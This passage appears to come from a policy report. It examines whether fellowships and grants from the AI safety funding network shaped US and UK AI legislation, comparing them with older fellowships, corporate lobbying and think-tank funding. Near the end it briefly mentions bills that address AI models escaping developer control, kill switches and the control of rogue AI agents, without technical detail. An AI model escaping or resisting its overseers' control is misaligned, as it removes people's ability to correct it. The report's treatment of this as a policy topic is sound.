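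That finding applies more closely to the AI safety network's methods than any finding about donors, since the network funds research organisations as well as fellows. But in 2017 a staffer could easily tell a conservative think tank from a liberal one, whereas AI safety groups have never fitted neatly on the left-right scale. If officials' attacks on effective altruism in September 2026 lead Republican staffers to see the network as hostile, the same memo could become less persuasive to them.

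### The same briefing from an advocate and a staffer

Experiments in state legislatures come closer to a fellow's situation. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four, run between 2016 and 2018. The most relevant one was in the lower house of a southern state, where 81 legislators were considering 16 bills on veterans' affairs. An advocate, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the legislators, briefed some of them in person. Others got the same information from a staffer who worked for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, and the rest got no briefing. For each legislator in the first two groups, the researchers picked four of the bills at random.

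The advocate met 22 of his 24 legislators, but he made them no more likely to cosponsor the bills. The staffer met 25 of 29 and raised the rate of cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points. The raw difference was more than 10 points, but the staffer had by chance covered two popular bills unusually often. The 4-point estimate corrects for this.

Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trusted the nonpartisan staffer more than an outside advocate. However, the experiment had only one advocate and one staffer, so the staffer may have been better at explaining bills. An earlier experiment with the same staffer also found that his briefings worked, which makes the effect more credible but doesn't show whether it came from his position or his personal qualities.

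The other three experiments were in a northern state with a more professional legislature. Lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research on student aid and building grants, hoping they would tweet their support. The research had no detectable effect. In the fourth experiment, no legislators tweeted, whether or not the lobbyist had written to them. An emailed fact sheet is a weak form of lobbying, and the proposals were already close to a decision. Camp and colleagues accept that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators choose subjects and write the text. The free labour that Hall and Deardorff describe would also be most useful then.

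A fellow works as an aide, like the staffer, but has an outside sponsor, like the advocate. If legislators trusted the caucus staffer because he had no outside sponsor, they might discount a fellow's advice once they thought about who was paying. If they trusted him because he worked among them, they should trust a fellow too. In that case, a funder would gain more influence by placing a person in an office than by sending the same person to brief it, as critics of the fellowships fear.

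Informal contact may also build trust. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Christian Grose and co-authors, in which lobbyists tried to win over legislative staff on an education budget item. Meetings in the capitol building had no clear effect, but when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner, the legislator became 12 percentage points more likely to support the item publicly. This finding is relevant to the untraceable dinners that the AI Policy Leadership Network organises, although those dinners bring together experts with no particular bill in mind, rather than one lobbyist asking for one favour.

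### What senior staff think voters want

Advisers can also affect a legislator by changing what the office believes about public opinion. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey that asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors to guess what share of their constituents supported five policies: background checks for gun sales, limits on carbon emissions, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage. The paper compares these guesses with estimates of opinion in each state or district, based on large national surveys.

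Of the congressional staff who answered, 91% underestimated support for background checks and 78% did so for carbon limits. On the Affordable Care Act, every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repeal and nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it. Staff with more years in Congress were no more accurate, nor were those whose bosses faced close elections.

Staff members' own opinions better predicted their mistakes. Staff who supported a policy estimated their constituents' support for it to be 17 to 36 percentage points higher than staff who opposed it did. Psychologists call this egocentric bias. A fellow worried about AI could make the same mistake and sincerely tell a senator that voters are worried too, while a fellow who dismisses the danger could underestimate voters' concern. Offices log calls and letters by subject, so they can check such impressions, but only if constituents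 contact them about AI.

Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups than on liberal and membership groups also made larger errors. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues could not separate business ties from conservative politics, because most of the business groups in the survey leaned right. The AI safety network resembles the business groups in that a small number of professionals do most of the talking, although it is neither a business lobby nor a mass membership organisation. Staff who hear mainly from professionals may easily mistake their views for the public's.

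Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also used a list experiment, a way of asking about things people would rather not admit. Half the staff saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative and a union representative, and reported how many, but not which, had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half did the same with a list that added a group that had given money to their boss's campaign. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which suggests that about 45% of staff had gained a new perspective from a donor group.

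This figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) from just below zero to about 98%. A staffer can also gain a new perspective without changing position, and the group may have offered a good argument that had nothing to do with the donation. In another experiment, staff treated letters from businesses as more representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary constituents. Both results concern groups that have economic weight in a district or help pay for campaigns, which a fellowship sponsor usually does not.

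Only 101 people took part in the survey, a response rate of 9.6%. They resembled senior staff generally in most measurable ways, although 54% worked for Democrats, compared with 43% of all senior staff. A larger problem for applying the results to AI is that this survey and the one by Furnas and colleagues both took place years before ChatGPT, on subjects where the parties had long-standing positions. Staff may be easier to sway on AI policy when it is new to them than on long-debated subjects such as guns.

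Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also cite evidence that staff affect what legislators do. Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan found in 2016 that members of Congress who exchange senior staff behave more alike than expected from the members' own characteristics. Some of this similarity may still come from hiring, since offices pick aides who suit them. The aides in that study were also more senior than most fellows, so the finding is more relevant to fellows whom an office later hires and promotes.

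### Money and policy across many issues

Other scholars have compared what different groups want with what the government does. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) covered 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and among people richer than 90% of Americans, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the proposal within four years. Once they accounted for the views of the affluent and the interest groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no connection with the outcome.

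Critics such as Peter Enns replied that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, so a government that follows one group mostly satisfies the other. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals in the same data. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Counting wins doesn't measure how strongly each group felt, which Gilens and Page's method partly captures. But when two groups agree so often, it is hard to tell with any statistical method which one the government was responding to.

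Neither side's results reveal much about Moskovitz and Tuna. Someone at the 90th income percentile is a well-paid professional, not a billionaire. The study measured the opinions of a whole income group, not the work of a single foundation, and did not examine how preferences reached the government. Gilens and Page's findings give reason to worry about unequal influence in general, but they are not a basis for estimating the effect of one fellowship programme.

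For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors spent up to four years following each of 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on. The side with more money was only slightly more likely to win. Rich and poor groups were often on the same side, and defenders of existing policy had a large advantage because nothing changed on most issues.

This does not show that money is harmless. Groups that could not afford a lobbyist had little chance of getting their issue into the sample, and existing policy may already favour those who were rich in the past. The lesson for the AI safety network depends on whether it is seeking a new law or trying to block one. Supporters of licensing had to get Congress to act, while the companies that opposed it only had to prevent a new law. Baumgartner and his co-authors also stress policymakers' limited attention. A fellow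 can increase the attention an office gives to AI by advocating for the subject full-time, when the office might otherwise leave it for the next year.

### How to study fellows directly

A campaign donor may want a vote or a favour in return for money, while a fellowship sponsor supplies labour and may ask for nothing, so research on vote-buying reveals little about fellowships. But the lack of a bargain is less reassuring than defenders sometimes suggest, because in Hall and Deardorff's model lobbyists can influence legislators without one.

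Camp and colleagues randomised bills as well as legislators, and their method would work well for studying fellows. An office that expected to consider twelve AI bills could toss a coin for each one to decide whether the fellow or a permanent aide briefed the senator. Fifteen offices would then provide 180 decisions to compare instead of 15. Decisions within an office would not be fully independent, but comparing them would still be much more informative than comparing whole offices.

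Senators might refuse to let chance decide whether a fellow briefs them on an important bill, and a briefing on one bill could affect a senator's view of the next. The experiment would also miss the effect that the subsidy model predicts, that an office with a fellow takes up more AI bills. Measuring that effect still requires comparing the office with similar offices that have no fellow.

A survey like the one by Furnas and colleagues could test the effect of disclosure more cheaply. Researchers would show congressional staff the same short memo on an AI bill, varying only whether they described its author as a permanent aide, a fellow, or a fellow whose sponsor and main donor they named. They would then ask how much each staffer trusted the memo and whether they would pass it to the senator. If naming the donor made no difference, disclosure would still help voters and journalists, but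 offices would need another way to guard against one-sided advice, such as a second opinion from the Government Accountability Office.

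## Comparison with company lobbying, think tanks and older fellowships

Private organisations have paid for congressional fellows and policy research for decades, as defenders of the AI safety network point out, but the older programmes differ widely in who pays, what subjects they cover and how much trouble they have caused. It is fairest to compare Horizon's fellows with other fellows, and the network's research grants with other donors' gifts to think tanks. Company lobbying is harder to compare because public records measure it differently from grants.

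### Older fellowships

The American Political Science Association (APSA) has sent fellows to Congress for more than 60 years and has over 2,200 alumni. It describes its programme as a model for fellowships in all three branches of the federal government. AAAS started its programme in 1973 with seven scientists in congressional offices, and its *Program History* lists 281 fellows for 2024–25. AAAS (2026) counted only 148 for 2025–26, with 38 going to Congress and 102 to the executive branch, although slow security clearances can change the total early in the year.

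The AAAS fellowship programme takes scientists and engineers from many disciplines. Most of its money comes from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits, and it has more than 30 partner scientific societies, so a single private donor would struggle to steer the whole programme. A society that sponsors a fellow can still have an interest in the fellow's work, as the American Nuclear Society did in the Senate's energy bill.

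In 2023 AAAS added six fellows specialising in AI. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that the idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. Mundie suggested it to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July, then asked friends who ran technology companies to fund it. By October the fellows were in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. Horizon's $150,000 grant to AAAS went to the same programme, so AI companies and the AI safety network funded the same six fellows.

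AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing fellows or offices. Tim Stretton, who had criticised Horizon two months earlier, also criticised this arrangement, saying most people would worry if large banks paid for Banking Committee staff. His complaint is stronger here than against Horizon, because the companies would have to obey any rules the fellows helped to write. But AAAS named the companies, so a senator could take their interests into account. The AI group continues, with six of the 38 congressional fellows in 2025–26.

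The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's health fellowship also dates from 1973 and is the best precedent for a programme with one donor and one field. The National Academy of Medicine runs it with the foundation's money, and more than 300 people have taken part, according to the academy's *Robert Wood Johnson Foundation Health Policy Fellows*. The academy, then called the Institute of Medicine, recruited widely for the first class. It sent out over 3,000 brochures and asked 114 medical schools and academic health centres to nominate candidates, according to the fellowship programme's *Building Cohorts*. It received 43 nominations, interviewed 12 people and chose six.

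The health fellowship has no well-known scandal, but critics could ask it the same questions they ask Horizon. The foundation's wealth came from shares in Johnson & Johnson, which makes drugs and medical devices, and fellows work in offices that write health laws. Coulton (2024), in *Bridging Practice and Policy*, describes one alumnus whose most memorable experience as a fellow came during the passage of a bill. The health fellowship has two advantages over Open Philanthropy's original programme. An established academy chose the fellows from the start, and "health policy" covers so many disputes that paying for health fellows reveals little about which problems the donor wants Congress to tackle.

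Travis Moore told Roll Call that he modelled TechCongress on the health fellowship. While working for a House member on a cybersecurity bill, he had found that nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions. He had to ask a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". His first funder was nonetheless a technology billionaire, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that TechCongress had been independent for two years and no longer took corporate money.

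Several foundations now support TechCongress. The Ford Foundation gave $615,000 in November 2023, the Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* page lists $250,000 in 2024, and the Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* page lists $450,000 in both 2023 and 2026. In 2023, Good Ventures alone gave Horizon several times the combined total of these grants. TechCongress has made 140 placements since it began. TechCongress (2025) hoped to recruit 20 fellows for 2026, up from 14, but 16 started.

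TechCongress also limits its fellows' subjects less than Horizon does. Moore said in 2023 that it was a "red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. The programme has since introduced subject tracks, but its 2026 fellows have expertise in fields including climate resilience, defence technology and government modernisation. It places equal numbers with each party. By late 2025, roughly a quarter of its fellows (35 of more than 130) had become permanent congressional staff. This is a more useful measure than Horizon's count of alumni in "policy" jobs, because it shows how often Congress gains an expert of its own. Moore said two-thirds of fellows would like to stay, so a shortage of posts seems a bigger obstacle than a lack of interest.

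Some programmes advertise their corporate backers. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows in House offices in 2023, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Both companies denied any influence over the choice of fellows or offices. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thought the arrangement was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical.

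Graves's own organisation, the Foundation for American Innovation, teaches people who mostly have policy jobs already. Its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* was an eight-week, part-time course for 20 people in summer 2026, with a stipend of $1,500. Of the 38 participants and alumni it listed that spring, 15 worked in Congress, including three on the Senate Commerce Committee and one each for Senators Josh Hawley and Todd Young. The foundation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* is the same course under a new name, and its listed experts include the chief technology officer of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. Another think tank, R Street, runs the *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, an off-the-record course for congressional staff with what it calls a "market-oriented lens".

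Teaching from a declared political outlook is therefore common. These courses give their sponsors less influence over an office than a fellowship does, because the office still pays the aide instead of receiving free labour from a sponsor. Funders also support organisations outside their usual camp. Open Philanthropy gave the Foundation for American Innovation $552,500 for research and advocacy on AI safety, and Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* records a further $423,500 in July 2024 as an "exit grant", which a funder makes when it ends its support. Neither record mentions the fellowship.

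### Eric Schmidt's network

The closest parallel to Horizon involves Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a large investor in AI companies. His philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, contributed to a fund at the Federation of American Scientists that paid for fellows in government. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* cites a March 2022 Politico report that Schmidt Futures had paid at least two staff members of the White House science office through a fellowship programme. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) notes that one of them later became the office's chief of staff. The House Republican Conference's *Biden’s Science Office Indirectly Funded by Big Tech Foundation* quotes Politico's finding that more than a dozen officials in the 140-person office had been Schmidt's associates.

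The office's general counsel, Rachel Wallace, later filed a whistleblower complaint about the potential conflicts of interest. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked the office for its communications with the Federation and for details of the staff whose salaries the Federation paid. Schmidt Futures responded in its *Statement on Science Funding* that it was one of 20 contributors, that a neutral party administered the money and that it had no control over specific appointments.

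Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook". The similarities are considerable, since Schmidt and Moskovitz are both technology billionaires who paid for government staff through a nonprofit and funded think tanks that advised the government. Schmidt had the more obvious financial conflict because he was investing heavily in the industry, whereas Moskovitz promised to give away any return from Anthropic. But if Schmidt's fund really had 20 contributors, Horizon's fellows were more closely linked to their main donor than Schmidt's fellows were to him.

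A privacy group and Republican politicians complained about Schmidt's fellows more than a year before Politico wrote about Horizon, which weakens the charge that people object to this kind of funding only when effective altruists provide it. Their criticism also weakens the defence that such funding is routine and therefore harmless. One U.S. Senate bill on AI included a section on "certifications and audits of temporary fellows", so legislators have considered checks on fellows in general.

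### Company lobbying

In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent $6 million between them, according to figures Transformer took from regulatory disclosures. Meta and Google together spent about seven times as much as the two newer companies. A separate count by Issue One, a group that tracks money in politics, is consistent with these totals. It found that large technology and AI companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, Quartz reported. Three-quarters of Meta's and Google's annual totals is about $32 million, which would leave $18 million for Microsoft, OpenAI and the other companies.

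Axios' *AI+ Government* reported early in 2026 that the newer AI companies were raising their lobbying spending from quarter to quarter but still spent far less than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic had hired three more lobbying firms since December. Full totals for 2026 will not be available until companies file their fourth-quarter reports in January 2027.

Comparing these sums with the network's grants does not reliably show which side has more money, because they cover different things. Meta's $26 million covers all its federal lobbying, including work on children's safety and privacy, and its reports do not give a separate total for AI. Lobbying totals also exclude much of what a company can do to influence policy, such as donations to think tanks, advertising, election spending and gifts like Google's to the AAAS fellowship. A philanthropic grant may cover several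 years of salaries, rent and research by people who never speak to a legislator.

Open Philanthropy's two grants to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) total $97 million, more than twice what Meta and Google together spent on lobbying in 2025. Spread over the seven years from 2019 to 2025, they average about $14 million a year, less than Google alone spent on lobbying in 2025. Neither comparison shows who had more influence on AI law, because CSET studies many subjects and most research is not lobbying. Adding up grants can also count the same money twice. Horizon's $150,000 would be counted once when donors gave it to Horizon and again when Horizon gave it to AAAS.

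A fairer test would compare what each side spends on lobbying over the same AI bills, but American law does not require them to report spending by bill. Researchers could instead count lobbyists, meetings or hours of staff time. Even these counts would leave out advantages that cost companies little, such as their employees' technical knowledge. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a plan for how the government should regulate AI, and legislators noticed it without the help of a fellow in a Senate office.

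Companies justify their access much as the network does. In *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026), Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, a group affiliated with a pro-industry super PAC, calls it a "dangerous fantasy" to write rules while keeping AI's builders at a distance. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, accepts that the government should collect information from companies but thinks they should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues that governments often don't know what questions to ask and need industry's knowledge, although campaign money and the movement of staff between industry and government have damaged public trust.

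Leamer's argument supports consulting with companies, but it does not help a senator tell when a company is misleading them. A TechCongress fellow could help with that just as well as a Horizon fellow, and perhaps better on a bill that affects OpenAI or Anthropic, since Horizon's largest known donor has close ties to both.

### Think tanks and their donors

Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. In 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the centre as almost entirely dependent on this donor. A spokesperson, Tessa Baker, said CSET had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised AI's present harms.

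CNAS also received several grants from Open Philanthropy to study the dangers of advanced AI. One, in 2020, supported the work of Paul Scharre, who has since argued for licensing advanced AI. He may already have held that view before the grant. CNAS says it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from a broad range of sources.

Those sources include the defence industry. *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), a study by the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less military foreign policy, examined 50 leading American foreign policy institutes. It found that they received more than $110 million from foreign governments and more than $34 million from large defence companies over about five years. CNAS was among the largest recipients of defence money. More than a third of the institutes disclosed nothing about their donors, so the true totals are probably higher.

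These donors often have a clearer material interest than Open Philanthropy. A company that sells missiles can profit if a think tank recommends buying them, and a foreign government can gain an ally's support. But CSET's dependence on one donor is extreme even for a think tank. Open Philanthropy's two grants to CSET came to nearly as much as all the foreign government funding the Quincy Institute counted across 50 think tanks, although the periods differ slightly.

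New America, a large Washington think tank, has a wider spread of donors. Its *Our Funders* lists more than two dozen that gave at least $1 million in 2026, including Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Gates Foundation and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. Having many donors does not protect a think tank from controversy. In 2017 New America parted ways with a team of monopoly researchers after they praised a European fine on Google. Its president denied that Google was responsible for the split.

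New America's list gives the size band of each gift but not the exact sum, and it gives most readers little idea of what the gift was for. Open Philanthropy's records of direct grants usually state the amount, date and purpose. It has been more open about these details than many donors to think tanks, though grants made through donor-advised funds are still hard to trace.

### Ordinary and unusual features

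| Feature of the network | Closest precedent | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Private money pays for fellows in public offices | AAAS, TechCongress | Ordinary |
| A donor chooses the fellows' field | Robert Wood Johnson health fellows | Ordinary |
| Donors pay for policy research | New America, CNAS | Ordinary |
| One donor dominates both research and fellowships on one issue | Schmidt's network | Unusual |
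| The first organisers sought fellows who shared the funder's priorities | Foundation for American Innovation's course | Unusual for full-time office staff |
| The funder has personal ties to companies the rules would cover | Schmidt's investments | Unusual in degree |
| Advocates claim to act for all of humanity | Environmental charities | Unusual for a lobby, common for a charity |

A dominant donor matters more in AI than in health because Congress has fewer other experts to consult on AI. Moore told Bordelon that health care already had decent representation in Congress, while technology did not. Senators who doubt a health fellow's advice can easily find another specialist. In 2023, a senator seeking a second opinion on a Horizon fellow's AI advice might have called RAND or CSET, which the same donor also funded.

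Shared belief is easier for voters to judge when it has a familiar political label. People who elect a conservative senator expect the senator's aides to attend conservative courses. Few voters have an opinion on longtermism, and they could not have guessed from a senator's party that the office had taken a fellow from a programme that looked for longtermist sympathies. Horizon no longer asks for such sympathies, so it is much less unusual in this respect than it was in 2021.

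The personal ties go beyond the board seat, the marriage and the investment in Anthropic. In 2016 Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, a year before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI when Politico investigated in 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was once Holden Karnofsky's roommate. Such connections are common among people who have long worked in the same small field, and none of them proves favouritism, but selling shares, as Ian Hogarth did, would not remove them.

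A trade association speaks for companies that pay its dues and can leave if they dislike its positions. A union's members can vote out its leaders. People who warn that AI may destroy humanity claim to protect everyone, including those who disagree with them and those not yet born, but the people they claim to protect can't dismiss them. Environmental charities make similar claims, and so do companies when it suits them. Altman, for example, called his 2026 proposals "people-first policy ideas".

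A common practice is not necessarily acceptable. Many Senate offices failed to file disclosure forms for AAAS fellows, and Stretton thought that company funding for AAAS's AI group and Horizon's funding both created conflicts of interest. Kevin Kosar raised another problem, common to every programme, that technology fellows typically leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office hosted one of the AAAS fellows, told Bordelon that more money for permanent experts would reduce the need for fellowships.

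Critics should therefore apply the same rule to all sponsors. If Congress barred fellows from working on any subject in which their funders had a policy interest, it would have to restrict fellows backed by technology companies as well as those backed by Coefficient Giving. Even TechCongress might not qualify, because the Ford and Hewlett foundations also have views on technology policy, unless Congress defined "interest" as a financial stake. That narrower rule would apply most directly to company-funded fellows, and would affect Horizon's only to the extent that their donors stood to gain from companies they had invested in.

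## Whether access changed policy

Anyone who claims that an adviser changed a policy has to show four things. The advice must have come before officials made up their minds, and it must have reached someone with power over the text. The final wording should share unusual details with the adviser's proposal. Finally, officials must have been unlikely to do the same thing without the advice. This is the hardest to show, because several groups usually want the same policy.

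Suppose a scientist gives a senator a paragraph that the senator later puts in a bill. If two companies had already proposed much the same rule to the senator, the scientist changed little beyond the bill's wording.

### Licensing of advanced AI

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (AGORA, 2023). It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report serious incidents.

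The timing and access are consistent with the AI safety network having influenced the senators. Jeff Alstott had sent his licensing plan to congressional staff that April, and Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says its director told a House committee in June that the government might need a new body "to license AI software". But Sam Altman of OpenAI had also urged Congress to adopt licensing, so the senators could have taken the idea from a company. In its response to the framework, CSET explained how its research related to the senators' proposals but did not claim to have helped write them.

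Comparing the framework's wording with Alstott's plan reveals little, because *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quoted only a few words of the plan. Much of the framework deals with subjects outside the network's main concerns, so the senators evidently listened to more than one group. It would let people sue AI companies over breaches of privacy and civil rights, ban sexual deepfakes of real people, and give anyone affected by an AI decision the right to a human review.

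Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023 (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). He and Hawley introduced a bill on 29 September 2025, almost two years later than he had hoped, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Under the bill, the Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and companies could not sell an advanced model until it met the safety criteria (Nextgov/FCW, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). This is close to licensing. A year later, the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

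Blumenthal's 2023 fellow would normally have left before the bill appeared, even after a second fellowship term. Blumenthal may have stayed interested because the fellow had persuaded him, but Hawley kept up the effort just as long, and Politico named no Horizon fellow in Hawley's office.

Hawley has since turned to liability. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he says he does not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence and wants companies to pay for the damage their AI agents do. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill to make developers and users liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

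### Biden's reporting rules

RAND confirmed that its researchers helped draft President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is direct evidence of access. It is uncertain what Biden would have done without their help.

Whatever RAND achieved through Biden's executive order did not last long, because Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Advisers who work on an executive order do not have to persuade Congress, but the next president can revoke it.

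Trump later adopted something similar. In June 2026 he asked companies to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to selected partners, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The review was voluntary, but that month the administration also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from public use, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic at the end of the month. Leicht calls the overall result "a licensing regime by executive fiat".

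The administration had scrapped Biden's rules, and its officials would soon attack effective altruism by name, but it still wanted to see powerful models before their release. Governments may therefore adopt such policies once models seem dangerous enough, whoever advises them. But models were much weaker in 2023, so this does not prove that Biden would have required reports then without RAND's involvement. RAND's most likely effect was to speed up the rules and improve their technical details.

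### Chip exports and the GAIN AI Act

RAND and CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded, have both claimed some influence over export controls. Jason Matheny told RAND staff that their analyses had informed new controls, and CSET wrote that its work "has informed export and outbound investment controls". Neither named a provision that officials would have left out without its research.

Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The Washington Examiner reported that the Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill. Congress then left it out of the final law. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) notes that the provision had supporters in both parties but that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed it.

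Banks probably did not need a fellow to persuade him. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a separate bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require licences to export certain AI chips. Its Republican sponsor, Brian Mast, said the issue was "the future of military warfare". A Horizon fellow had once worked on export controls for this committee, but one former fellow's work cannot explain such a large majority.

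David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, shared a post claiming that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staffers were orchestrating Mast's bill. Mast acknowledged that the Trump administration had provided "technical assistance" with his amended text.

The issue returned in November 2026, after The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of a major Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset. Legislators circulated new restrictions for the next defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported including some of them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four bills that supplied provisions, including Mast's but not the GAIN AI Act. Even if Banks's fellow wrote his entire bill, the policy that has come closest to becoming law came from other legislators' bills.

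### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. In late 2026 the government still had not introduced one.

The network had better access in Britain than in the United States. Jade Leung, who co-founded GovAI, advised the prime minister directly, the AI Security Institute employed many researchers from safety organisations, and more than 125 legislators supported ControlAI's campaign. If access were enough to produce a law, Britain should have been among the first countries to pass one.

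The network may have influenced the promise itself. Labour could have promised rules for AI in hiring, policing or welfare, but it chose to regulate the few companies that most worry people concerned about catastrophe. Making the promise was easy, but a bill would take up parliamentary time and could antagonise American companies whose investment ministers wanted. The institute's voluntary tests may also have made a law seem less urgent.

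Andy Burnham responded to the institute's letter in November by repeating its warning in public and setting up a cabinet committee, but neither step required any company to do anything.

### Who wrote the bills of 2026

Members of Congress proposed many AI bills in 2026. The table lists the main ones on advanced AI, based on WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and, for the Senate draft, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

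| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) and four others | Independent assessments of AI companies; the commerce secretary could suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Developers must be able to shut their systems down |
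| Superintelligence ban, announced in September | Bernie Sanders (Independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Federal guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents |
| Senate draft, reported in September | Senate negotiators | Duty of care for AI companies; power to block unsafe models; override of state AI laws |

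Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, thinks the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. His opinion carries some weight because he could easily have credited the network's lobbying. But some of the drafting had started earlier. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said in late July that he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

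Wiblin also wants people to draft good legislation now, so that it is ready for the next shocking incident. If Congress passed such a draft after a disaster, it would have acted because of the disaster, but the draft could have determined which rules it chose.

The clearest documented example of outside drafting comes from a company, Anthropic. In October Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had offered to legislators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that Anthropic confirmed the draft was its own and said it had been promoting the same ideas since June. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt over 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model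 escaping its developer's control.

These thresholds closely resemble those in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June, before the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft also defined a catastrophe as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. But the resemblance is poor evidence that either side copied the other, because both drew on state law. Politico found that Anthropic's language mirrored California's AI laws, and Leicht describes the congressional draft as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws.

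Matching thresholds are weaker evidence of borrowing when both sides had a common source. As a rough illustration, suppose a researcher starts with a 30% belief that one side borrowed from the other. The thresholds would match 90% of the time if it did, and might match 80% of the time if it didn't, because both sides used California's numbers. The match then raises the probability of borrowing only to about 33% (0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.56)). A shared detail that would appear in unrelated drafts only 5% of the time would raise it to about 89% (0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.035)).

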